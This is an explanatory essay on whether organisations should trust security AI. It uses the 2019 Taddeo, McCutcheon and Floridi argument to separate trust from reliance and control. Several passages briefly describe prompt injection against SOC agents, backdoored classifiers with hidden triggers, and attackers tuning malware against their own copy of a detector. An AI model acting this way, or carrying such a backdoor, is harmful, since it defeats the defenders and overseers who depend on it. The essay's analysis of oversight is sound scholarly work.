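# Is trust in AI for cybersecurity warranted? Trust, reliance and the delegation of security tasks

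## What security work is given to AI, and what would it mean to trust it?

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and the data on them against theft, tampering and disruption. Many organisations do this work day to day through a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that monitor their systems, investigate alerts and respond to attacks. Security AI, meaning any AI system that protects computers and networks, now does some of this work. It includes malware classifiers, which sort files into harmful and harmless, and AI agents, which plan and take actions through software tools to reach a goal.

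People disagree about how much of this work should be left to software, and under what supervision. In *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword* (2019), Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi argued that trust in AI for cybersecurity is unwarranted, but that organisations can and should keep delegating tasks to it while keeping it under control. Their claim depends on what the tasks are and on a precise and rather narrow sense of "trust".

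### One suspected intrusion, from alert to repair

According to *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026), the core work of every SOC is to collect data, detect threats in it, triage the resulting alerts, investigate the ones that matter and respond to real threats. Suppose that at two in the morning a laptop in an accounts department runs a program that nobody there has used before, and the program connects to an unfamiliar server abroad.

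Security software on the laptop records the program, and a network sensor records the connection. Both records go to a central log system called a SIEM (security information and event management), where rules look for suspicious patterns and raise an alert. Of the security staff surveyed for *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% said their team responds to alerts from software on laptops and other endpoints, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users. AI can do some of the detecting. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), a government guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, suggests using it to spot unexpected communication between services or connections to known malicious addresses.

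The next step is triage, in which a first-tier analyst either closes the alert or escalates it for deeper analysis. Triage is difficult because there are so many alerts. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises face more than 3,000 a day and cites a 2025 survey in which two thirds of SOC teams could not keep up. In one large operational environment, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts would still give analysts about a hundred false alarms for every real attack. Older automation learned triage from analysts' past decisions. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one such system, AACT, which closes benign alerts and escalates critical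 ones.

If the alert on the accounts laptop is not dismissed at triage, the next step is to find out who was logged in, where the program came from, and whether it has turned up on other machines. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the IT firm Dariel, told IT-Online that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering this material before making any judgement. He sees most of the value of AI so far in this step, where an agent can collect the logs and provide a summary with the evidence attached. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes such a workflow, in which several coordinated language models query log sources to put an alert in context.

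AI agents that investigate alerts can miss much of an attack. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM. They gave language-model agents 1,247 alerts to close or escalate and left them to choose their own searches. All five common designs missed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts. Empty searches often misled the agents. Four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack-related alerts for which their queries returned no records, although an empty result shows only that one particular search found nothing.

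The same team then built a design in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. This cut the share of attacks missed to 3.1% and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. The underlying model did not change, so the arrangement around a model can matter a great deal. The low miss rate needs some caution, though, because the team drew its design from failures on these same alerts, attacks made up 18% of the sample rather than a hundredth of a percent, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of automated probing of a web server.

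Once the evidence points to a real intruder, the SOC has to contain the damage. It can cut the laptop off from the network, disable the accountant's login or block the foreign server. Software can take narrow steps like these within seconds. Slankamenac argues that speed matters most at this stage, because early detection achieves little if the response has to wait for approval.

In the last stage, repair, staff remove the program, restore the laptop from a clean copy and close the hole that let the intruder in. AI can check restored systems against a known baseline and look for holes before anyone uses them. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a pilot in which teams from nine British government organisations spent a month and £13,000 in model fees scanning their public code with frontier models. The scans produced 407 findings. One flaw let an outsider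 run code on an automated build system behind a key government digital service by posting a specially structured comment on a proposed code change. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses, but the Centre concluded that "finding isn't the same as fixing", because each finding still had to join the ordinary queue for patches and the agents produced candidates far faster than people could check them.

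### Advice and state-changing actions

Security AI that ranks alerts, summarises logs or recommends isolating a laptop gives advice, and the network does not change until somebody acts on it. Disabling an accountant's login is a state-changing action, meaning that it alters a live system. A mistake there locks an innocent employee out of her work.

Designers can restrict a system to advising. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a prototype triage agent with a software layer that permits only read-only actions and logs every decision. The agent scored perfectly, but it was tested on only six synthetic alerts, which is too few to be strong evidence. Official advice also relies on the distinction between advising and acting, and the Australian guide recommends that a person approve state-changing actions before they happen.

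Closing an alert is hard to place in this scheme because it changes no live system but can still lead to harm. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may receive no further review, so an attack behind it can continue undetected. An organisation that asks only whether an action changes a system will overlook one of the most consequential things a triage tool does.

### How three kinds of security AI reach an output

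A malware classifier is trained on a large collection of files that people have labelled malicious or harmless. Software turns each file into a list of numbers, called features, which describe properties such as its size or the system functions it calls. Training adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its scores separate the two groups as well as possible. The classifier then scores each new file, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. A stricter threshold catches more malware but also blocks more harmless files. The same method works on alerts. Ndichu and colleagues write an alert filter as a function f: ℝᵈ → {pass, suppress}, which uses an alert's d features to decide whether to pass or suppress it. In both uses, the classifier can judge a new case only by its resemblance to the labelled ones.

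An anomaly detector builds a statistical description of normal activity from past records, such as which servers the accounts laptop contacts, at what hours, and how much it sends. It needs no examples of attacks. It scores new activity by how far it departs from that description. Some detectors treat a system's log as a sequence of events and flag sequences that depart from the learned pattern. The connection at two in the morning would score high, but so might an accountant finishing the annual accounts from a hotel abroad, because the score measures unfamiliarity and much unfamiliar activity is legitimate. An intruder who behaves like an ordinary employee may score low.

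A newer AI agent is built around a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to continue a text plausibly. The model receives the alert, some instructions and a list of tools. Its output may be a request to search the logs for every connection to the foreign server. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model then uses the longer text to produce its next step, which may be another search, a verdict with reasons or, if the agent has the permissions, a command to isolate the laptop. Earlier systems processed evidence through a fixed procedure, whereas the agent's path depends on what it has read so far, which makes it more flexible but also harder to test in advance. The agent also reads emails, tickets and logs that an attacker may have written, and Slankamenac warns that an attacker can try prompt injection, which means placing text in this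 material so that the model treats it as an instruction.

### Robustness, response and resilience

Taddeo and colleagues, writing before such agents existed in SOCs, sorted the work into robustness, response and resilience, according to what it does for the protected system. Robustness is a system's capacity to keep behaving as expected when it processes erroneous inputs. AI can improve it through software that tests and heals itself. Response is the capacity to defeat an attack autonomously, refine later strategies based on what worked, and possibly launch more aggressive counter-operations each time. Resilience is the ability to withstand attacks, which AI supports by detecting threats and anomalies and helping analysts retrieve information.

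By these definitions, most of what happened to the accounts laptop before containment counts as resilience, although some readers may use that word for recovery after damage. Containment counts as response, which also includes striking back at the attacker. This division has held up fairly well. Its three groups closely match the tasks listed in the British AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which are hardening systems, improving detection and investigation, and automating mitigation and response.

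The 2019 paper uses "robustness" in two senses. In the list of tasks, it describes the system being protected, such as a hospital's network. A few pages later, it describes the AI, which should keep behaving as expected when an attacker disturbs its inputs or its model. A tool may make the hospital's network more robust against faulty inputs and still be fooled by an attacker's carefully altered data. The case against trust concerns the robustness of the AI.

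### What organisations use in 2026

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 77% of surveyed organisations have adopted AI for cybersecurity, mainly for detecting phishing (52%), responding to intrusions and anomalies (46%) and analysing user behaviour (40%). In Crowley's survey of 444 security staff, published by the SANS Institute, a training body, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% without any agreed place for them in the team's procedures. Most teams buy their tools rather than build them, and 38% of respondents use a vendor's product without customising it.

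Neither survey measures how much the tools can do on their own. A phishing filter that has run for years and an agent with permission to disable accounts both count as adoption.

### Trust, reliance and three separate questions

Taddeo and colleagues define trust as delegating a task with no, or almost no, control over how the trustee carries it out. Someone who relies on the trustee also delegates the task, but keeps some control over how it is done, including the power to stop it.

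Someone going away for a fortnight might ask a neighbour to feed the cat. An owner who hands over the key and makes no further arrangements trusts the neighbour. An owner who also has a camera in the kitchen, and a cousin with a second key who can take over, relies on the neighbour, though the task is the same. On the 2019 account, the neighbour's trustworthiness combines how likely she is to feed the cat, given her past behaviour, with how much the owner risks if she does not. Trust is warranted when an adequate assessment of her trustworthiness supports it. An owner who gives the key to a stranger trusts without warrant, even if the stranger feeds the cat.

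Trust in an AI system can be unwarranted either because the system is unlikely to behave well or because nobody can tell how likely it is to do so. The 2019 argument against trusting AI for security relies mainly on the second reason.

An organisation trusts an AI agent in its SOC if it lets the agent isolate laptops and never examines what it did. It relies on the agent, rather than trusting it, if it gives the agent the same job but records every action, limits which machines the agent can touch and keeps a way to switch it off. Reliability, by contrast, is how consistently a system performs its task correctly under stated conditions. A detector may be very reliable on last year's malware, but that record doesn't show how it would perform against a file designed to deceive it.

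Arguments about trust in AI tend to confuse three questions. One is whether people do trust these systems, which can be studied through surveys and observation, though the evidence is easy to misread. The World Economic Forum concludes that trust is still a barrier to adoption, because organisations name insufficient skills (54%), the need for human oversight (41%) and uncertainty about risk (39%) as their main hurdles. But a shortage of skills is hardly distrust, and an organisation that insists on oversight may still be willing to rely on the tool. Crowley worries about too much trust, with analysts accepting output they cannot check.

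Whether people should trust security AI depends on how it behaves, how much harm a failure would do, and whether anyone can assess either. Surveys of attitudes can't settle that. Whether software can be trusted at all is a philosophical question. Someone who thinks trust is possible only between persons will say that nobody can trust a malware classifier in the proper sense, but will still want to know which classifier to rely on. When Taddeo and colleagues call trust in these systems unwarranted, they are making a claim about what people should do, and they assume that people can trust an AI system, rightly or wrongly.

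## Why did Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi conclude that trust is unwarranted?

The argument against trusting security AI takes up only a few paragraphs of the 2019 paper, most of them in a discussion of technical standards. Taddeo and colleagues did not number their premises, but a step-by-step version looks like this:

1. Trust is delegation with no, or almost no, control.
2. Trust is warranted only if it rests on an adequate assessment of the trustee's trustworthiness.
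3. Trustworthiness combines the probability of expected behaviour with the risk if the trustee fails.
4. If that probability is too low, or if nobody can assess it, the risk is too high and trust is unjustified.
5. Nobody can assess that probability for security AI, because the systems are opaque, they learn, attacks on them can stay hidden, and nobody can test every input.
6. So trust in security AI is unwarranted.
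7. Organisations can and should still delegate security tasks to AI that performs them well, provided that they keep some control.

The conclusion that trust is unwarranted follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The advice to keep delegating also assumes that control reduces the risk enough to make delegation worthwhile. Taddeo and colleagues proposed three safeguards to reduce that risk: in-house development, training against simulated attacks, and constant monitoring against an identical copy of the system.

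Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi also objected to the AI standards that governments and standards bodies were drafting in 2019, which aimed to win users' trust. If trust means giving up control, a standard that wins trust also encourages people to stop monitoring the AI. They therefore called the goal of trustworthy AI in cybersecurity "conceptually misleading" and wanted standards to aim at reliability. This criticism depends heavily on their definition of trust, which not all philosophers accept.

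### Where the definition came from

The definition comes from Taddeo's *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010), which is about trust between programs, such as software buyers and sellers in an automated market. Before one program trusts another, it calculates the proportion of the other's actions towards a similar goal that succeeded. It then compares this proportion with a threshold, which depends on what it would risk and gain by doing the job itself. If the threshold is 0.95, a seller with 970 good deliveries out of 1,000 passes, and the buyer can save the effort of supervising it.

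If a seller has no history, it has no ratio, but Taddeo wrote that the two programs can still trade without trust, as Robinson Crusoe and Friday dealt with each other at first. Under the 2019 advice, an organisation may likewise use a system whose trustworthiness it cannot measure, but should not trust it.

The two papers differ on whether a good record predicts future behaviour. In 2010 Taddeo described high trustworthiness as a guarantee of future good behaviour, and compared it to the founding year under a firm's name, as in "Smith & Son 1878". In 2019 Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi held that an AI system's past behaviour does not predict how well it will resist future attacks. The most likely explanation is that the later paper is about systems under attack. A seller in the 2010 model may let the buyer down, but no outsider secretly alters the seller between sales.

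In a 2020 talk hosted by the analyst firm KuppingerCole, Taddeo argued that when AI protects national infrastructure, the stakes alone make trust very problematic, even without considering how predictable the system is.

### Why a good record may show little

Suppose a malware classifier has correctly sorted 100,000 files in the past year. That record is good evidence of how it will handle ordinary files, but Taddeo and colleagues argued that it does not show how the classifier will perform against a future attack or whether someone has already tampered with it.

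An attacker can buy the same product, alter his program until the product stops flagging it, and send only that version. The classifier's average performance on 100,000 past files is little evidence of how it will handle a file chosen because the classifier misses it.

Testing cannot easily close this gap. If an attacker can switch 50 features of a file on or off without breaking the program, the file has 2⁵⁰ possible versions, about 1.1 quadrillion. A laboratory testing a million versions a second would need nearly 36 years to test them all. Ten more features would raise this to about 36,500 years. Taddeo and colleagues concluded that assessing robustness is often computationally intractable.

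An attacker could also tamper with the classifier by adding wrongly labelled examples to its training data, so that it passes any file containing a particular string of characters. This is a backdoor, and the string is its trigger. Taddeo and colleagues gave the example of a road-sign system trained to classify any stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed-limit sign. The corrupted classifier can give the same results as a sound one until it receives a file with the trigger.

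Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why the record does not help here:

odds of a backdoor after seeing the record = odds before × P(record | backdoor) ÷ P(record | no backdoor)

If none of the 100,000 files contained the trigger, the good record was just as likely with a backdoor as without one, so the final fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. A manager who thought there was a 1% chance of a backdoor should still think so after a million more correct verdicts on files without the trigger.

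The reasoning about backdoors holds whenever a corrupted system and an uncorrupted one have behaved alike on every input so far. How often attackers achieve this against real security products is a technical question. But the claim about future attacks seems too strong. A classifier that missed most of last year's attacks will probably miss many of this year's, and one that has withstood months of attacks by skilled testers deserves more confidence than one that nobody has attacked. Taddeo and colleagues recommended regular adversarial exercises, which would have little point if performance against known attacks were no guide to performance against new ones. It would be more defensible to claim that a system's record on ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how it will perform under attack.

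Their wording also becomes stronger as the argument goes on. They wrote that opacity, learning and the nature of the attacks make a system's future behaviour "hard to evaluate", and that hidden attacks impair the assessment. But the principle that makes trust unjustified is about a probability that is "not assessable". Something hard to assess may still be possible to assess roughly, and a rough assessment is sometimes enough.

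### Does opacity prevent assessment?

A neural network classifies a file using a very large number of numerical weights, and nobody can easily trace which of them mattered or why. Taddeo and colleagues took this opacity as one reason why nobody can assess the system. Computational reliabilists disagree. According to *Grounds for trust* (2019), researchers are justified in believing a computer simulation's results if the process yields trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow every step.

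*Beyond transparency* (2025) defines reliability in this sense as an algorithm's propensity to produce true outputs in most cases, which is more than a record of past success. Evidence for this propensity can come from outside the algorithm. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, list indicators including technical robustness and compatibility with established scientific practice. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also counts as evidence how communities such as clinicians and nurses come to endorse or dismiss a system.

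This is a good answer to the claim that opacity alone rules out assessment. Doctors can test fracture-detection software on thousands of X-rays without understanding its weights. But intruders, unlike fractures, change their appearance to avoid detection. A system's propensity to be right holds over some range of cases, and in cybersecurity the attacker helps to choose the cases. Opacity still matters, mainly because it makes tampering harder to find.

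Learning creates a similar problem, because a detector that keeps adjusting to new data will differ slightly from the version whose performance was recorded. An organisation could freeze the detector and test each update before installing it, although a frozen detector may fall behind new attacks.

### Does "not assessable" mean "too risky"?

Taddeo and colleagues concluded directly that the risk is too high because nobody can assess the probability. This does not follow if risk means the actual danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of risk gives the example of a person who does not know whether a grass snake is poisonous. She is in no danger of poisoning, because grass snakes have no poison. A security tool that nobody can assess may likewise be safe.

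People also often act without knowing the probabilities. Hansson (2004) argued in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that almost all real decisions are like this, and that decisions with known probabilities are mostly simplifications. If an unknown probability were always enough to make trust unwarranted, hardly any trust would be warranted.

The best reply is that the argument is about whether trust is justified. Someone who picks up a snake she cannot identify has acted without good reason, even if it turns out to be harmless. If so, the 2019 paper should have claimed only that nobody has shown the risk to be low enough. That claim is still enough to make it wrong to drop all control over a system that protects a hospital or a power grid. But the evidence needed to justify trust must then depend on how much harm a failure would do.

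### A £500 check on a £2m failure

Suppose a firm lets an AI tool close alerts. A serious failure, in which the tool dismisses a real intrusion, has probability *p* each week and would cost the firm £2m. The firm can pay an analyst £500 a week to re-examine the closed alerts. She misses 20% of failures, and the firm loses nothing from the ones she catches.

The check saves 80% of the expected loss, so it pays when

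500 < 0.8 × *p* × 2,000,000

which means when *p* is greater than 0.03125%, or about one failure in 3,200 weeks. Now suppose that all the firm knows is that *p* lies somewhere between 0.01% and 5%.

| Value of *p* | Expected weekly cost without the check | Expected weekly cost with the check | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | £200 | £540 | Drop it |
| 0.03125% | £625 | £625 | No difference |
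| 1% | £20,000 | £4,500 | Keep it |
| 5% | £100,000 | £20,500 | Keep it |

Comparing expected costs does not settle whether to drop the check, because which option has the lower expected cost depends on where in the range the probability lies. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for choosing when someone has only a range of probabilities. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compared three of them in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. All three reject an option if some other option does better at every probability in the range, but that test rules out neither keeping the check nor dropping it.

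Other ways of comparing the options do give an answer, but they lead to different choices. A cautious firm compares the highest expected costs, £100,000 without the check and £20,500 with it, and keeps the check. An optimistic firm compares the lowest, £200 without the check and £540 with it, and drops the check. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) gives another numerical example in which such rules recommend different choices.

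A third approach, expected utility theory, requires a single probability. Under this theory, people should choose the option with the best average result, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. The firm has to weigh up the possible values of *p* and use their average. The amount of evidence behind that average then makes no difference to the choice, which critics count against the theory, as *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) explains. So a strict follower of the theory cannot treat "nobody can assess it" as a separate reason for caution.

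She would probably keep the check anyway. Suppose she is 99.5% confident that *p* is 0.01% and allows a 0.5% chance that it is 5%. Her average is then about 0.035%. The possible loss is so much larger than the £500 price of the check that even this small chance of a high *p* makes the check worth paying for.

This supports the practical advice in the 2019 paper, at least for failures on this scale. But the answer changes if a failure costs only £2,000, perhaps because the tool merely decides which newsletters count as junk. The check would then be worth its cost only if *p* were above 31.25%. The whole range from 0.01% to 5% lies below that, so the firm should drop the check and delegate without control, even though it knows no more about *p* than before.

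That is a counterexample to the principle as Taddeo and colleagues stated it. Elsewhere in the paper, they did vary their demands with the stakes, allowing small and medium-sized firms to adopt only some of their safeguards but insisting on all of them for national security and defence. It would have been consistent to vary their conclusion about trust in the same way.

The 80% catch rate is also an assumption. The analyst may catch only 10% of hidden failures that an attacker has designed to look normal to her, and the check is then worth its cost only when *p* is above 0.25%. If she would catch none, the firm is spending £500 a week for nothing. So a firm that cannot assess the tool may not be able to assess the check either, and its ignorance is not automatically a reason for more control.

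### Could bounds on the probability be enough?

If the firm could show that *p* is below 0.03%, dropping the check would be cheaper whatever the exact figure, so that upper bound would be enough to warrant trust in the tool.

A bound this low is hard to establish from experience. By a common rule of thumb, *n* independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. To bring the bound down to 0.03125%, the firm would need 9,600 weeks without a failure, or about 184 years. It could shorten the wait by pooling records from many similar firms or running many tests at once.

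Taddeo and colleagues could reply that such a bound holds only if next week resembles the weeks on record, and attackers have every reason to make it different. A long run of quiet weeks may mean only that nobody with a working attack has used it yet. This reply is strong against bounds based on ordinary operation. It is weaker against bounds based on determined attempts to break the system, though even those cover only the methods the testers thought of.

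A firm may find it easier to limit the loss from a failure than to make one less likely. If the tool can affect only five laptops, a failure may cost thousands of pounds instead of millions. But such a limit is a form of control, so the firm would then be relying on the tool and not trusting it. The argument against trust is weak when the task itself keeps the loss small, as with the newsletters, because nobody has to impose a limit.

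### Would the argument also condemn ordinary software and human analysts?

Much of the argument also applies to conventional software, which follows instructions written by programmers rather than learning from data. A large conventional program has too many possible inputs to test them all. Its makers may have hidden a backdoor in it, and years of reliable operation do not rule out a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw that the maker does not know about or has not yet fixed.

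One reply is that experts can read conventional code. When they find a flaw, they can usually point to the faulty lines and correct them, and they can sometimes prove that a small program meets its specification. Nobody can read a neural network's weights in this way. This difference matters less to a customer who buys a closed product and never sees the code. Taddeo and colleagues could also accept the comparison, since careful organisations control conventional software by patching it, restricting its permissions and monitoring what it does. Their conclusion would then no longer be specific to AI.

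The comparison with human analysts is more awkward. An analyst can take a bribe or fall for a convincing lie. Nobody can see her reasoning directly or test her in every situation, and she changes as she learns. If she has secretly agreed to ignore one intrusion, her record before it will look just like an honest colleague's. A long career can also hide a basic fact about someone. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification.

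The argument would have a serious problem if it ruled out trust in people generally. Taddeo argued in *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly* (2017) that a society without trust in doctors, teachers or drivers would spend a significant part of its time and resources checking their work. She added that supervising every run of a machine-learning algorithm would make the technology unfeasible to use, but that no supervision at all could be dangerous.

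The best reply is that attackers can't corrupt people in the same way as software. An attacker who wants to bribe analysts has to approach them one at a time, and any of them may report him. To fool a classifier, he can practise on his own copy, unseen, as often as he likes, and a trick that works on one copy will work on every identical one. An analyst who takes a bribe also risks her career and her freedom. These differences make it easier to set rough bounds on how often analysts betray their employers, and they limit how far one betrayal can spread.

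The differences are only of degree, though, and they don't justify leaving a single analyst free to act on a critical network without any control. Most security teams log what staff do and often require a second person to approve dangerous changes. For high-stakes work, then, the argument also applies to people, and it supports roughly the controls that good practice already requires.

The 2019 paper also does not compare the AI with the alternative. In Taddeo's 2010 model, the threshold for trust depended on how well the trustor could do the job itself. A SOC that cannot keep up with its alerts is already missing some attacks, often without knowing how many, so an AI tool with an uncertain failure rate may still be the better choice. That is a strong reason to delegate, and perhaps to accept lighter supervision if closer supervision would take analysts away from more useful work.

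### A claim about evidence, not about the meaning of "trust"

Some philosophers go further and hold that nobody can trust an AI system. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) reject this conclusion but set out the reasoning behind it in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. The argument is that something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations towards the person who trusts it, and AI systems have none of these. Calling an AI system trustworthy, or even untrustworthy, is therefore a category mistake, like giving a number a colour. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the expert group behind the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

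Russell Hardin took a similar view of machines in a passage quoted in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025). He would not trust an automaton in the usual sense of the word, even if its makers had programmed it to serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily.

Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi did not conclude that trust is unwarranted. They objected that people trust security AI on too little evidence, and they called the goal of trustworthy AI misleading because it encourages people to give up control that they need. In her 2010 paper, Taddeo had described the Chicago police as trusting a network of cameras to recognise dangerous situations, and had defended the view that programs can trust one another.

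Taddeo and colleagues limited their 2019 conclusion to the period in which the assessment of trustworthiness "remains problematic", so better evidence could change it. A dependable method for finding backdoors, for example, would weaken their case. But someone who agrees with Hardin would still deny that anyone could trust the software, however well it performed.

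## Does trusting a system mean giving up control over it?

A manager may say she trusts an analyst and still review his work once a month. By the 2019 definitions, she only relies on him, because she has kept some control. But if trust can survive some checking, the claim that trust in security AI is unwarranted may be little more than advice to keep checking it.

Suppose a firm uses an AI tool to monitor 20,000 laptops. If an intruder seems to control one, the tool isolates it from the network. It isolates about 200 laptops a week without prior approval from anyone. Every Monday an analyst spends two hours examining 20 of the previous week's isolations. She can change the tool's settings or switch it off.

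By the 2019 definitions, the firm relies on the tool, since the firm can stop it. The boundary between reliance and trust is vague, however, because Taddeo and colleagues allowed trust to include a "very minimal" level of control, and two hours of review after the fact might count as that. They also wrote that monitoring should be continuous and that periodic checks were not enough. So the firm does not quite trust the tool in their sense, though it also lacks the control they recommended.

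### Trust as saved effort

In Taddeo's 2010 account, the source of the 2019 definition, trust is a property of a relation between two parties, not a separate relation. Taddeo restated this in 2017 with an example in which Alice tells Bob that the grocery shop down the road is closed. Because Bob trusts her, he starts looking for another shop without walking there to check or asking how she knows. The relation between them is communication, and trust changes it by saving Bob some effort.

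In 2010 Taddeo wrote a buyer's trust in a seller as T(P(A, B, g)), where P is A's purchase of goods g from B, and T is the trust that applies to that purchase. Because T applies to the purchase and not to B alone, trust is always for a particular task. A buyer who trusts an eBay seller to deliver has no reason to trust him as a lawyer. Similarly, a firm may trust a tool to isolate laptops without trusting it to delete accounts.

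The 2010 paper also has a formula for how much trust is present:

y = (1 − 2*x*)³

Here *x* is the share of its resources that the trusting party spends on the task, including supervision. The level of trust, *y*, runs from 1 when it spends nothing to −1 when it spends everything. Zero is neutral, and negative values mean distrust. Suppose *x* = 1 stands for the 40 hours a week that an analyst would need to do the tool's job by hand. The two-hour audit then gives *x* = 0.05 and a trust level of about 0.73. Ten hours of checking would lower the level to about 0.13, and twenty hours would lower it to zero.

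These figures are not measurements. Taddeo allowed other odd powers for different circumstances, and with a fifth power the two-hour audit leaves a trust level of 0.59. But trust in this model is a matter of degree, and a firm that audits its tool can still trust it a good deal. The same paper also contains the yes-or-no version, since it describes the absence of supervision as an effect of trust. The 2019 argument uses only that version.

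Another problem is that the formula measures effort, not control. Suppose the firm drops the audit and installs a switch that stops the tool automatically after ten isolations in an hour. The switch takes none of the analyst's time, so *x* is zero and the formula puts trust at its maximum. Yet the firm has kept an important power over the tool, so by the 2019 definition the firm still only relies on the tool. An organisation deciding how to supervise software should probably care more about the power it keeps than about the hours it spends, so the 2019 definition is better on this point.

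In the 2017 paper, Taddeo worried about what she called "trust and forget", in which people delegate to a technology and stop noticing it until something goes badly wrong. Her example was COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the software had wrongly rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Taddeo thought warning messages and other design fixes would help only case by case. She called for rules on transparency, liability and meaningful human oversight.

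Defining trust as delegation without supervision is most likely compatible with asking for oversight, because the person who delegates need not be the one who oversees. A judge need not supervise every calculation if courts and legislators monitor the software's overall performance. If this reading is right, the firm could trust its tool in the 2017 sense while somebody else checked it.

### Trust that allows for checks

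*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) developed the idea of saved effort into a general account of how people use AI. In this account, relying on something means acting on the supposition that it will do a certain thing. Every case of reliance has a degree of trust, which falls as the user puts more effort into monitoring and rises with the user's confidence that the system will succeed.

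Ferrario gives the example of a lung specialist who uses an AI system to read X-rays. Like his colleagues, he accepts its correct predictions and overrules the wrong ones. But he also studies the technical documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. His reliance is as appropriate as theirs but much less efficient, and in Ferrario's terms he trusts the system less. The extra work may prove useful later, if what he learns gives him good reason to check less.

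Hospital policy may still require him to carry out certain checks, but his trust can grow anyway, Ferrario argues, because he can become more confident while doing the same amount of checking. So if an insurer required the Monday audit, the audit would show little about how much the firm trusted its tool, and the firm might trust it a great deal. Under the 2019 definition, the firm would be relying on the tool no matter how confident the firm became.

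One problem with this account is that a firm can monitor a system less without becoming more confident in it. If a firm cancels its audit because the analyst has left, for example, few people would say that its trust has grown. Ferrario accepts that nobody has tested the model systematically and that it still needs a fuller explanation of where the user's confidence comes from.

Other definitions also leave room for checks. The philosopher Annette Baier, whom Ferrario quotes, wrote that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits", which still allows for some audits. Degli-Esposti and Arroyo, in *Trustworthy humans and machines*, cite an influential definition from management research by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that person. On this definition, the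 audit doesn't show whether the firm trusts the tool. A better test would be whether the firm would leave the tool running if the audits stopped for a month.

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone argued in *Trust and control* (2000) that control can increase or reduce trust depending on the circumstances, since it can make the other party more or less reliable. They distinguished control that aims to prevent mistakes from control that aims to prevent damage after a mistake. An audit can help prevent mistakes when the trustee is a person, because an analyst who expects a review may take more care. An upcoming audit doesn't change how software behaves, so auditing a tool improves it only if the analyst then changes its settings or the vendor improves the product to keep the contract.

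A weekly audit is a slow way to limit damage. If the tool wrongly isolates an employee's laptop on a Tuesday, the analyst might not notice for six days. In practice the employee would ring the help desk, but nobody would ring about an intruder the tool had missed.

Engineers who study automation often ask instead whether people trust a machine to the right degree. In a 2004 paper that Ferrario discusses, John Lee and Katrina See defined calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. If one in five of the firm's isolations were a mistake, checking them for only two hours a week would suggest too much trust in the tool. If the tool made one mistake a year, an analyst who re-examined every isolation would trust it too little.

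Ferrario objects that the advice to match trust to trustworthiness is circular without a definition of trust in AI, and proposes matching reliance to the system's capabilities instead. Security AI poses a more serious problem for both approaches. A firm can't calibrate trust or reliance without knowing roughly how capable the tool is, and according to the 2019 argument, nobody can adequately assess this when attackers are trying to deceive the tool. Redefining trust as a matter of degree turns the conclusion into a claim about how much trust the evidence supports, but doesn't answer the argument.

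### What security engineers mean by "trusted"

Security engineers use the word "trusted" in a way that can surprise outsiders. Degli-Esposti and Arroyo quote the security engineer Ross Anderson, who defines a trusted component as one whose failure can break the security policy (the rules the system exists to enforce) and a trustworthy component as one that won't fail. The trusted computing base is the minimal set of components on which the whole system's security depends. A password checker with an undiscovered flaw is trusted because it belongs to that set, but it isn't trustworthy.

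If the firm's policy is that compromised laptops come off the network and all others stay on, its AI tool became a trusted component when the firm allowed it to isolate laptops. The Monday audit doesn't change this, and neither would constant monitoring, unless somebody could step in before a failure did harm. To make the tool less trusted in this sense, the firm has to depend on it less, perhaps by running a second detector alongside it or by keeping it away from the most important machines.

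An engineer could therefore follow all the 2019 advice and still call the AI a trusted component. In her terms, the 2019 complaint would be that organisations are making AI a trusted component without adequate evidence that it is trustworthy. She would also distinguish control from dependence, since a firm can dislike a tool and monitor it constantly but still have no defence if it fails.

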